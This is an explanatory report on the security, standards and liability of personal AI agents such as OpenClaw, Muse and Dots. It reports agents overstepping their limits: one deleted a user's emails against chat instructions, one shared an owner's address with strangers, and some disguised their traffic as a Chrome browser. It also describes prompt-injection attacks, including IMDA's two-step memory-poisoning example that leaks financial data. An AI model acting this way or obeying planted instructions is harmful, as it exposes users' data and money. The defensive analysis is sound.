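Home routers are a worse precedent. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over as many as 600,000 routers, cameras and similar devices, largely by trying about 60 common factory passwords. Many owners never noticed, because the devices kept working while criminals used them to attack other people. *OpenClaw or Open Botnet?* (guofei, 2026) warns that criminals could use hijacked agents in the same way. Owners have less reason to notice an agent attacking someone else at night than to notice a stolen password.

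### Who will be left running their own agent

Several companies now sell or give away safer or simpler versions of OpenClaw, and optimists expect these to raise the minimum level of security for everyone. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, for example, adds a sandbox. Microsoft built its Autopilot agent on OpenClaw and contributes improvements to the shared code, including tools for checking that an agent follows a company's policies. Hobbyists who use OpenClaw can therefore benefit from work Microsoft did for its own customers. OpenClaw has also become a non-profit foundation with full-time staff.

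Pessimists expect careful people to leave self-hosted agents. The security company CertiK advises non-technical users to wait for more mature, hardened versions, and those who take this advice may well choose Muse or Dots instead. Suppose that 60 of 100 owners are careful and have a 1% chance of a serious incident each year, while the other 40 have a 10% chance. The average risk is 4.6%. If 50 of the careful owners switch to a hosted agent, the average among the remaining owners rises to 8.2%, even though their individual risks haven't changed.

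Rising incident rates among self-hosted agents would therefore be weak evidence that OpenClaw was getting worse. But the departures could hurt the people who stay, because careful owners are the ones who report flaws, review skills and answer questions on Reddit, and some of that help would be lost.

Some of the people who stay are not hobbyists. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people, including students, retirees and office workers, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen in March 2026 to have its engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. A month later Tencent (2026) launched an international version of QClaw, a packaged OpenClaw that takes three minutes to set up. QClaw could protect beginners well if Tencent chooses strict settings and keeps every copy up to date. If it only makes installation easier, more people will install agents they can't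 secure.

Optional protections won't help these newcomers much. In June VirusTotal (2026) offered an add-on that checks files while the agent works, but the add-on blocks known malware only if the owner changes a setting. Looking for protection can also be risky, since Koi found fake security scanners among the malicious skills.

The optimists are probably right that new copies will be more secure, because packaged versions and better installers can give beginners settings that only an expert would have chosen in February. The pessimists have the better case on copies that people set up early and left alone. Which group of copies matters more depends largely on whether automatic security updates become the default, as they did for WordPress.

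## Written standards, testing and disclosure

Personal agents have no widely recognised safety label, so someone choosing between Muse, Dots and a packaged OpenClaw such as QClaw can't use one to compare them. A shared standard could provide one. It could also improve self-hosted agents, since a project that wanted the label would have to ship with the required settings. Governments and industry groups published many documents on agent security in 2026, but most only give advice.

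### From advice to law

The idea that an agent should check with its user before deleting things could appear in written advice or in a technical protocol. The advice might be worded as "keep control of important actions", and a maker faces no consequences for ignoring it. A protocol might specify the format in which an agent asks for approval, so that products from different companies can work together. An agent must use the right format to connect, but it may still be unsafe.

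A standard is checkable if it is precise enough for two testers to reach the same verdict. One example is a rule that an agent may delete no more than ten emails without approval. Certification means an outside body has checked a product or company against a standard and issued a certificate, which it can withdraw. If the law requires a standard, the state can also penalize violations.

In June 2020, less than four years after the Mirai botnet appeared, the European standards body ETSI published EN 303 645, a standard that sets defaults for connected consumer devices. Its first rule bans universal default passwords, which anyone can check by buying two cameras and comparing their passwords. Personal agents need rules as concrete as this one.

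### The American initiative

The US effort comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical guidance but does not regulate companies. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. NIST would help industry develop standards and promote American leadership in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols, and fund or carry out research on agent security and identity.

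Two consultations were already under way. One covered security, including weaknesses specific to agents, human supervision and how to respond when something goes wrong. The other covered how an agent should identify itself and prove what it is allowed to do. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients that the resulting documents would not be binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence what large buyers and financial supervisors expect.

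The identity project began with businesses in mind. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project initially left out external agents from untrusted sources, which seems to include a stranger's Muse visiting an airline's website. A company can register its own agents and give each one an identity, but an airline doesn't have that control over its customers' agents. If a customer has given an agent their password, the airline may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

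NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future* calls consumer agents the greater challenge for this reason. It recommends replacing shared passwords with access tokens, strings of characters that each stand for a particular permission. When the Lisbon traveller connects a calendar, the calendar service can issue a token that lets the agent read events but not delete them. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. Safer ones expire quickly or work only for a program that can also prove it holds a secret key. NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens in September, but wrote them for organisations.

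*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, is the initiative's most relevant publication so far. It sets out ten principles, which cover both business and consumer agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the risks increase, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

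More than 600 consultation responses helped shape these principles, but the principles aren't specific enough to serve as a test. For example, Muse's "allow always" option gives an agent permission with no obvious end date. That fits poorly with "temporary", but an assessor couldn't fail Muse for it without knowing how long "temporary" may last and which actions it covers. NIST also accepts that current technology can't fully satisfy every principle. It plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with worked examples.

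Other American guidance is less directly aimed at consumers. In spring 2026, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advised operators of critical infrastructure and defence systems to introduce agents gradually (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). In October, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for AI developers whose agents break out of their limits during training or testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

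### Singapore's advice to companies and users

Singapore has been quicker to address personal agents by name. In January 2026 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched a framework for organisations that use agents, covering risks such as unauthorised payments and theft of personal data (The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026)). The framework is advisory, and Singapore has no legislation specifically governing AI (Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*). Singapore's cybersecurity agency added technical guidance in June, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* describes as "not mandatory, prescriptive or exhaustive".

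In May, IMDA applied the framework to OpenClaw. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) cites a database that listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April, over 100 of them rated high and over 10 critical. The case study also describes OpenClaw's settings as permissive by default and advises owners to tighten them. IMDA writes that accepting the risks of giving an agent broad access should be a deliberate choice, not the result of overlooked default settings.

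Some of IMDA's advice is nearly specific enough for a standard. IMDA suggests that owners ask OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and check that it pauses, shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. IMDA also suggests asking the agent to do things it isn't allowed to do and confirming that the controls stop it. A laboratory could turn these suggestions into a test by using the same folder, wording and number of trials each time.

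IMDA also gives an example that would be harder to test. An attacker plants a note in the agent's memory to gather financial data in one place for efficiency, and later plants another to send any gathered data to an outside backup. Each note looks reasonable alone, but when the agent next prepares a financial report, it follows both and sends the data to the attacker. A test that checked one planted instruction at a time would miss this.

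On 6 November, after Meta launched Muse in Singapore, three government agencies issued an advisory for consumers. CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* reports that it gives Muse, Dots and OpenClaw among its examples. The advisory has five steps, which The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* sets out in detail:

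1. Limit the agent's access. Connect only the apps it needs, perhaps starting with a secondary email account, and keep it away from banking, government and healthcare accounts.
2. Keep control of important actions. Start with read-only permissions where possible, and choose one-time approval over "always allow".
3. Find out how the provider uses and stores information, and delete memories that are wrong or unwanted.
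4. Guard against scammers who hide instructions in emails, websites or calendar invitations. Watch the agent while it browses, and use only trusted add-ons.
5. Consider other people, whose details may appear in the user's messages and files.

This is good advice, and it fits what has gone wrong so far. The agencies warn against relying only on chat instructions to limit an agent, which is what Summer Yue did before her agent deleted her emails. Matt Robb would have avoided sending his address to strangers if he had approved each message separately.

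But the advisory asks users to do work that makers could do for them. Meta could make one-time approval the only choice for messages containing an address, and OpenAI could start every dot with read-only access. The agencies instead tell consumers that they remain responsible, and may be liable, for their agents' actions. People who read the advisory and change their settings will be safer, but they are probably a small and unusually careful group.

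### Industry lists and protocols

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. It includes hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory, malicious add-ons and users who trust an agent too much. Developers can use it as a checklist, and IMDA cites it. But it doesn't set an acceptable level for each risk, so a product can't pass or fail it.

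Protocols have spread further because companies need them to connect their products. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools, in November 2024. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of 30 prominent agents supported it by the end of 2025. MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, the system behind the screens where users approve one app's access to another.

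Those rules leave a lot to developers. In the November 2025 version of MCP, authorisation is optional. The specification also says that a person "should" be able to refuse a tool call, which in technical specifications means this is recommended, not required. An agent that never asks its user anything can therefore still comply. NIST points out that MCP also lets a tool ask the user for more information and warns developers not to use this to collect passwords, but a malicious tool can ignore the warning.

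Payment protocols offer more definite protection. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user digitally signs a record of what the agent may buy. The Lisbon traveller could sign permission for one flight to Lisbon costing under £200, and the seller and the payment company could check that the purchase matches. If a planted instruction made the agent try to buy a £900 laptop instead, the purchase would fail that check, but the instruction could still steer the agent to a worse flight. OpenAI and Stripe launched a rival protocol the same month, so sellers may have to support both.

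Login protocols are less mature. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give an agent its own login, tied to its owner's identity. In August, NIST described this work as still in its early phases.

Formal standards bodies have concentrated on AI in general. ETSI's EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, lets auditors certify how a company manages AI. A company with good procedures for assessing risks could be certified and still sell an agent that deletes emails without asking the user. European bodies are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, but they missed their original deadline of April 2025.

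| Effort | Kind | Covers consumer agents? | Sets their defaults? | Can a product fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's ten principles | Advice | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore's framework | Advice | Mainly for organisations | No | No |
| Singapore's November advisory | Advice | Yes | No, it advises users | No |
| OWASP's top ten | Advice | Yes | No | No |
| Model Context Protocol | Protocol | Yes | No, approval is only recommended | Only on compatibility |
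| Agent Payments Protocol | Protocol | Yes, for purchases | Requires signed permission | Only on compatibility |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Checkable standard | As AI systems in general | Not for everyday actions such as deleting email | In principle |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Standard with certification | No, it covers the company | No | No, but the company can |

Private certification is also available through AIUC-1, a standard that involves repeated technical testing. AIUC, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced it in 2025. The standard is aimed at companies buying agents for business use, so it gives the Lisbon traveller little help.

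### Do the documents agree?

NIST and Singapore's IMDA recommend many of the same things, which an optimist could take as a sign that a common standard is already forming. Both say that an agent should have only the access it needs, that a person should approve risky actions, and that someone should be able to check afterwards what the agent did. Both also want limits that don't depend on the model obeying its instructions. IMDA wants logs and off switches kept out of the agent's reach, and NIST wants an agent's permissions kept separate from its decisions about what to try.

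The documents agree, but they aren't fully independent of each other. IMDA's case study draws on OWASP's list and on the experience of companies including Microsoft and Tencent, both of which sell agents. Security engineers had also recommended least privilege for decades before anyone built an agent, so its appearance in every document is weak evidence that makers will soon adopt common rules.

The agreement also doesn't extend to the specific limits a standard would need. None of the advice specifies how many emails an agent may delete without asking, how long a permission may last or what attack success rate is too high. OpenClaw could keep its permissive defaults and Muse could keep "allow always" without going against any of the advice.

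The hardest detail to settle is when an agent must ask the user for approval. Singapore's agencies want agents to ask before sending messages, deleting or sharing files, or posting publicly. NIST warns of approval fatigue. Both are right, so a standard would have to choose which actions need a prompt, or let a reviewer model approve some of them instead of the user. Meta and OpenAI have made different choices, and each would prefer a standard that matched its own approach.

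Most products also fell short of the principle that agents should be identifiable. Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests so that websites could confirm their origin. Six used settings that made their traffic look like that of a person using Chrome. Makers have a reason to do this, because some websites block agents.

The evidence so far suggests that makers are converging on principles and on a protocol for connecting tools, but it doesn't yet show them agreeing on a safety standard that their products could fail.

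### How card companies enforced a standard

Payment cards show what it can take to turn principles into a standard that companies follow. In the early 2000s, the card companies each had their own security rules for shops, with Visa's dating from 2001. In December 2004 the main card companies combined their rules into one standard, PCI DSS, and in 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa set up a council to maintain it.

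The standard had 12 main requirements, many of them easy to check. Shops had to install a firewall, change the default passwords on their equipment and encrypt card numbers sent over public networks. The largest shops needed a yearly assessment, usually by an approved outside assessor, while small ones could generally assess themselves with a questionnaire.

The card companies enforced the council's standard through contracts. A shop that accepts Visa has an agreement with a bank, and the bank has one with Visa. In December 2006 Visa announced fines for banks of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not complied by the following autumn, and the banks could pass the fines on. Visa reported that compliance among the largest American merchants rose from about 12% in early 2006 to about 77% by the end of 2007, six years after its first rules. Most of the increase came after Visa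 announced the fines.

Compliance did not guarantee security. An assessor passed Heartland, a card payment processor, in April 2008. Attackers had already entered its network through SQL injection, and they went on to steal data from about 130 million cards. Target, an American retail chain, passed in September 2013. About two months later, attackers began copying 40 million card numbers from its tills.

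Visa said in 2009 that no breached company had turned out to be compliant at the time of its breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because investigators who search a large company after a breach will nearly always find some lapse. Companies also let their protections weaken between assessments. Verizon, whose staff carry out such assessments, found that 55.4% of organisations were fully compliant at an interim check in 2016 and only 27.9% in 2019.

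An agent could change much faster than a shop's tills. Meta or OpenAI can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so a certificate earned in March might no longer describe the product in April. The certifier would have to repeat its tests after every major update. It would also have to include attacks that the maker had not seen, because makers would otherwise train their models to pass.

It's also unclear who could play Visa's part. The card companies could set conditions for purchases by agents, but they have no say over email. Google has more power there. Since 2019 it has required many outside apps that handle Gmail data on their own servers to pass an independent security assessment. A hosted agent can fail this assessment, but Google designed it for conventional software, so passing doesn't show that an agent would ignore an instruction planted in a message. Google also sells a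 competing agent, Gemini Spark, and rivals would distrust any stricter test it wrote.

### What makers disclose

Until a standard exists, buyers have to rely on what developers choose to publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for information on 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025. For 25 of them, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests of the agent. The researchers found no information on outside testing for 23 of the 30, and no documented guardrails for 9. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

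These figures measure disclosure, so an agent with no documented guardrails may still have some. The researchers did not test any of the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments.

The totals also make consumer products look slightly worse than they were, because 13 of the 30 were business tools, which were missing 66% of the safety information the researchers wanted. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude were missing 44%, and browser agents were missing 60%. Perplexity's Comet was among the products with the most freedom to act without supervision, but there were no published safety tests of the agent.

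The main personal agents of late 2026 come with more disclosure than most of the 30 agents in the Index. Muse and Dots came out too late to be included, and OpenClaw was not on it. Meta and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts of how they confine their agents, and OpenAI has reported how often Dots exceeded their instructions in tests. Trail of Bits, an outside firm, has audited OpenClaw. But each project chose what to measure, so buyers can't compare the results. Gray Swan's tracker uses the same test for everyone, but it compares models, not finished agents with their filters and approval prompts.

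Companies can use bug bounties to bring in outside testers without waiting for a standard. A company offers money to anyone who reports a flaw privately, which gives it time to fix the flaw. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a bounty or at least an official way to report flaws. Sheasha describes how Meta ran a private bounty programme for Muse before the launch and opened it to everyone on launch day, with rewards of up to $300,000, or up to $130,000 for prompt injection.

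Rewards this large should attract skilled people, and researchers' reports of break-ins have led to fixes for every Muse user. But buyers can't tell from a maximum reward how many flaws remain. They would learn more if Meta regularly published how many prompt injection reports it had paid for and how long each flaw took to fix.

A bounty also pays only for what the company counts as a flaw. Muse had Robb's permission to share his address, so a researcher who reported the same behaviour might well have earned nothing. A standard could count that behaviour as a failure by requiring that permission to share an address with one buyer never extends to another.

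## Law, liability and commercial pressure

Most large American shops met the card companies' security standard after Visa announced fines, but nobody fines Meta when Muse gives a stranger someone's address. Premise 3 is that the pressures behind earlier protections also act on agent makers. Whether it is true therefore depends largely on who pays when an agent does harm.

### Why weak security can pay

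In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

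Buyers could reward a safer product if they could recognise one. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market in which half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer about $2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and soon only bad cars are left. Someone choosing between Muse and Dots has a similar problem. Both makers say they give each agent a separate computer and keep passwords from the model, but a customer can't check how well these protections work.

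Companies also benefit from reaching the market early, because software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers who have settled in find it hard to leave. Anderson therefore thought it rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". An agent that has spent a year learning its owner's habits would be hard to leave too.

Some of the harm affects people who never chose to use the product. When Matt Robb's agent arranged to sell his keyboard, the buyer came to Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. Mint reports that an automated message told the buyer "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available, and the buyer eventually left. He had made the trip for nothing and had no contract with Meta for the agent.

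An invented example shows how these incentives combine. Suppose a protection would prevent $50 million of losses in an agent's first year and cost the maker $10 million. Building it would also delay the launch, and the maker expects to lose $20 million of business to a faster rival. Society would gain from the protection, since it saves far more than it costs and the lost business mostly moves to another company. But the maker will add it only if:

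*share of losses that the maker bears × $50 million > $10 million + $20 million*

If the maker bears 5% of the losses, through refunds and departing customers, the protection saves it $2.5 million and costs it $30 million. It would have to bear more than 60% before the protection paid for itself. If it had no rival, 20% would be enough. Makers will therefore probably adopt cheap protections voluntarily, as they did with isolation and reviewer models, and put off expensive ones unless someone else changes the costs or benefits to them.

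### Default passwords

Governments changed the incentives for securing connected cameras and routers after the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of them in 2016. That October, attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, which made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. The cameras' owners lost almost nothing, and the makers had already sold them, so neither had much reason to fix the weak passwords.

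California passed a law on the security of connected devices in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, the maker can comply by giving each device its own password or by making the owner set a new one before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so owners can't sue under it.

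The UK's rules came into force on 29 April 2024, seven and a half years after the attack on Dyn. They ban universal default passwords and require makers to tell buyers how to report a flaw and how long security updates will last. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how many infections these laws prevented. Makers often sell the same device worldwide, so there is no obvious group of countries to compare, and millions of older devices are still in use. Attacks have continued. In late 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reported an attack of 29.7 terabits per second from Aisuru, a network of hijacked routers and cameras, compared with about one terabit per second for Mirai's largest attacks. A ban on shared passwords would not stop the methods Aisuru's operators used, because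 they relied heavily on software flaws and also broke into a router maker's update server.

A similarly concrete rule for agents, such as a limit on deleting emails without approval, would probably change their default settings. It would prevent accidents like Summer Yue's more reliably than it would prevent attacks.

### The shift in card fraud

In 2015, the American card companies changed who paid for fraud with counterfeit cards and let banks and shops decide what to do about it.

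When criminals copied the magnetic stripe on a payment card and used the copy in a shop, the bank that had issued the card usually bore the loss. From 1 October 2015, the shop generally bore it instead if the bank had issued a card with a chip, which is much harder to copy, and the shop could read only stripes. Shops could still keep their old terminals. For petrol stations, the change was postponed twice, to April 2021, because replacing pumps was expensive.

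Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had moved to chips fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. Some of that fraud may have moved to shops that still used stripes, so the figure overstates the overall gain. Criminals also moved online, where a chip doesn't help. Federal Reserve estimates show the change in the first full year:

| Fraud on US payment cards | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
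| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote, mainly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

Online fraud would have grown anyway as people shopped online more, so the shift did not cause the whole increase. Still, the shift quickly reduced one type of fraud but not the total.

The shift worked on shops because they could prevent the loss by buying a new terminal. With agents, the maker is usually best placed to prevent a hijacking, but the user, the bank or the shop is more likely to lose money. An equivalent shift would require Meta or OpenAI to refund any purchase the user did not ask for. No government or card company has made this a general rule.

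### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making secure defaults a legal duty. Since 11 September 2026, its reporting rules have required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that a flaw without evidence of malicious use does not trigger the reporting duty. A demonstration by researchers, like NebuSec's break-in to Muse, would therefore not have to be reported.

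The main duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027, when products will need a "secure by default configuration", as quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025). Fines for serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

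The act also requires products to ship "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A literal reading could ban every personal agent, because makers know that planted instructions sometimes work. But the act ties this requirement to an assessment of the product's risks, so regulators will more likely ask whether the maker has limited the damage sensibly. They have not yet decided whether an "allow always" button is compatible with a secure default.

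The EU Cyber Resilience Act may not cover all hosted agents. It covers apps that people install, but not necessarily software that runs remotely, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026). Remote processing is covered if the maker's installed product needs it to work. The act would therefore probably cover the agent behind a phone app, but might not cover one that people reach only through a website.

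The OpenClaw foundation will probably have lighter legal duties in the EU than a company that sells a version of OpenClaw. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an organisation supporting free software for commercial use can qualify as an "open-source software steward". From December 2027, a steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with regulators, but the act exempts it from fines. A company that supplies free software commercially can count as a manufacturer, which has the full set of duties. If Tencent sold QClaw, its version of OpenClaw, in the EU, it would probably have to ship it with secure defaults, but the foundation would not have to do so for the original.

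The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, covers compensation for damage caused by defective products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, and a missing security update can make a product defective.

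The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. If an agent permanently deleted someone's family photographs, the owner might have a claim, unless a free backup restored them. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of an unwanted flight, or the embarrassment of an email sent to the wrong person. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

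### An unwanted purchase in the United States

American federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but someone who gives an agent a card has arguably authorised it to buy things. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the lawyer Douglas Wood argues that the card issuer will say this if the agent overspends, and that the customer will have no legal protection against the loss.

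Wood's conclusion may be too sweeping, though it is plausible for an agent that misreads its instructions. A customer can still dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. If a criminal hijacked the agent and made it buy gift cards, the customer could argue that nobody had authorised the criminal. Debit cards carry a greater risk. Under federal rules, if a customer gives another person the means to pay from an account, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. Congress wrote these rules with people in mind, and it is unsettled how courts will apply them to agents.

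The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or mislead them. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle FTC charges over purchases that children had made in apps. After a parent typed a password to approve one purchase, the child could buy more for 15 minutes without it. The FTC objected that Apple had not told parents this.

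An "Allow always" permission raises the same question, and it has no obvious expiry. If an agent's maker did not clearly explain what the permission covered, the FTC could reuse its argument from the Apple case. But the agency would be acting after people had lost money, and a clear warning on the approval screen might satisfy it.

### Regulators and courts so far

The UK has put the most visible official pressure on Muse. Before Muse launched there on 24 November, the Competition and Markets Authority persuaded Meta to change its consumer terms. Meta must now use "reasonable skill and care" in providing the agent, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), which cites WIRED. Meta also warns in the terms that Muse may get things wrong or fail to complete an action as intended.

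Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, the ICO (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). But the head of innovation at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said that Meta had declined a suggestion to test Muse in the FCA's sandbox, a supervised trial with real payments. He added that such tests take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. Meta says it has engaged constructively with regulators.

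Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court, according to Legal 500's *New CMA Fines For Consumer Law Breaches* (2026). For Meta, that would be more than $16 billion, based on its 2024 revenue. But by November 2026 the CMA had imposed only about £12 million in total fines under these powers, mostly over pricing. Slaughter and May's *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements* (2026) reports that AI products are a new focus.

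Responsibility is clearer for a business's agent than for a customer's. Under CMA guidance from March, businesses are responsible for the agents they use, even if another company built them (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The guidance does not directly settle what happens when a customer's own agent orders the wrong item.

Meanwhile, companies have been writing contracts that put the responsibility on users. Unity, which sells software for making games, makes account holders responsible in its *Terms of Service* for anything an AI agent buys through their accounts. After Meta acquired Moltbook, a social network for agents, it made users solely responsible for what their agents do there, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Anderson called this practice liability dumping.

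Approval prompts can have a similar effect, because a customer who tapped "yes" on a wrong order will find it harder to blame the agent. Muse needs approval for every purchase in the UK, but users can give it lasting permission for other tasks, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Makers therefore have a legal reason to keep adding prompts, even if people don't read them.

Lawsuits have so far revealed little about who must pay for an agent's mistakes. In November Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina, sued Meta for $75,000. He had given his Muse agent access to his business's Facebook pages, and Meta's moderation system flagged the agent as a suspected hacker and disabled the pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026), citing 404 Media. Thomas's complaint is that Meta shut out its own agent.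 He says his agent drove the legal response.

### The race after Muse

OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Muse, which had topped the app charts and reached an estimated 2.8 million downloads in two weeks. The Indian Express reports that observers saw Dots as a response to Muse, and that Dots stumbled several times in live demonstrations. OpenAI must have started work on Dots well before Muse came out, so the timing is stronger evidence of competition over launch dates than of a hurried design.

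The cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News that the leading companies had rushed agents to market without enough security. He would like an agent to handle his paperwork but doesn't trust any commercial agent with his email or bank details. His view fits the account of Meta's engineers repairing Muse's virtual machines in the last days before its launch. However, Muse and OpenAI's Dots both launched with isolation and approval for purchases, and OpenAI held back a newer model the day before it released Dots.

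Meta launched its AI agent Muse in the UK despite a Reuters report the week before that employees had raised concerns about it. In one case, Muse had delivered a message containing random bank account balances. Most of the reported problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026), so going ahead may have been reasonable.

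Many users accept the risk. Chris Franco, who runs a marketing firm, lets Muse and Grok Bot search his Gmail. He told CBS News that an agent took ten minutes to find several subscriptions he wasn't using. He thinks he gets more in return for his data than advertisers ever gave him. If most customers agree with him, a maker that offers more features will attract more of them than one that offers stricter limits.

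But a frightening mistake can lead users to restrict the access that makes an agent useful. Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, a Romanian summary of an Associated Press report, adds that Robb's agent proposed a price $100 below his minimum, and that he later sharply reduced its access to his apps. Meta admitted the pricing error. An agent that can't read mail or send messages is of little use to its owner or its maker, so makers have a stronger commercial reason to prevent mistakes that users notice than leaks that go unnoticed.

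### Payment companies, insurers and gatekeepers

Some of the strongest pressure may come from other companies that lose money when an agent makes a mistake. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payment company Stripe. Meta describes Muse as the first agent that Link's purchase protections cover. These include free cover for lost or damaged items, compensation for price drops, free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases.

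The guarantee helps a user whose agent orders the wrong coffee maker, because the user can return it. It is much less likely to help with a non-refundable flight to the wrong city, and Meta's description does not mention fraud or hijacked agents. If agents caused many returns, whoever paid for the guarantee would have a reason to demand better confirmation screens or withdraw it.

Banks can limit losses before they happen. In a trial in the FCA's sandbox in November, an agent bought pizzas from Papa John's through Lloyds Bank and the payment firm TrueLayer. Media Drum World reports that the bank set a maximum for each transaction and each month, and that the agent never received the account's security details. In the UK, Muse instead pays with the customer's bank card, and a card number has no such built-in cap.

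After ransomware claims rose around 2020, many insurers pushed businesses towards better security by making two-step login a condition of cyber insurance. With AI, some insurers are instead limiting what they cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business that loses its cover may demand safer agents from its suppliers, but few households have a policy that would let an insurer influence how they set up Muse.

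App store rules and operating system protections directly affect the agents people use at home. Since November 2025, Apple's store rules have required apps to disclose when they share personal data with another company's AI and get permission first. Mediafax reports that Apple has also announced new protections for the Mac, warning that agents with more autonomy increase the risks of access to personal data. Apple could make every agent on its computers ask before reading messages, without Meta's cooperation, but it has much less control over an agent that reads mail on Meta's servers.

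Websites can refuse to deal with agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its Comet browser shopped in customers' accounts while posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent should have the same rights as the customer it works for. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a provisional order, finding that a customer's permission did not substitute for Amazon's, but an appeals court soon paused it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that other services are preparing for large numbers of agents competing for tickets and restaurant tables.

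Shops have commercial as well as security reasons for blocking personal AI agents. CBS News reports that customers who use Walmart's own shopping agent, Sparky, have baskets almost 40% larger than other shoppers' baskets. A retailer with such an agent may not want a rival's agent looking for the cheapest option.

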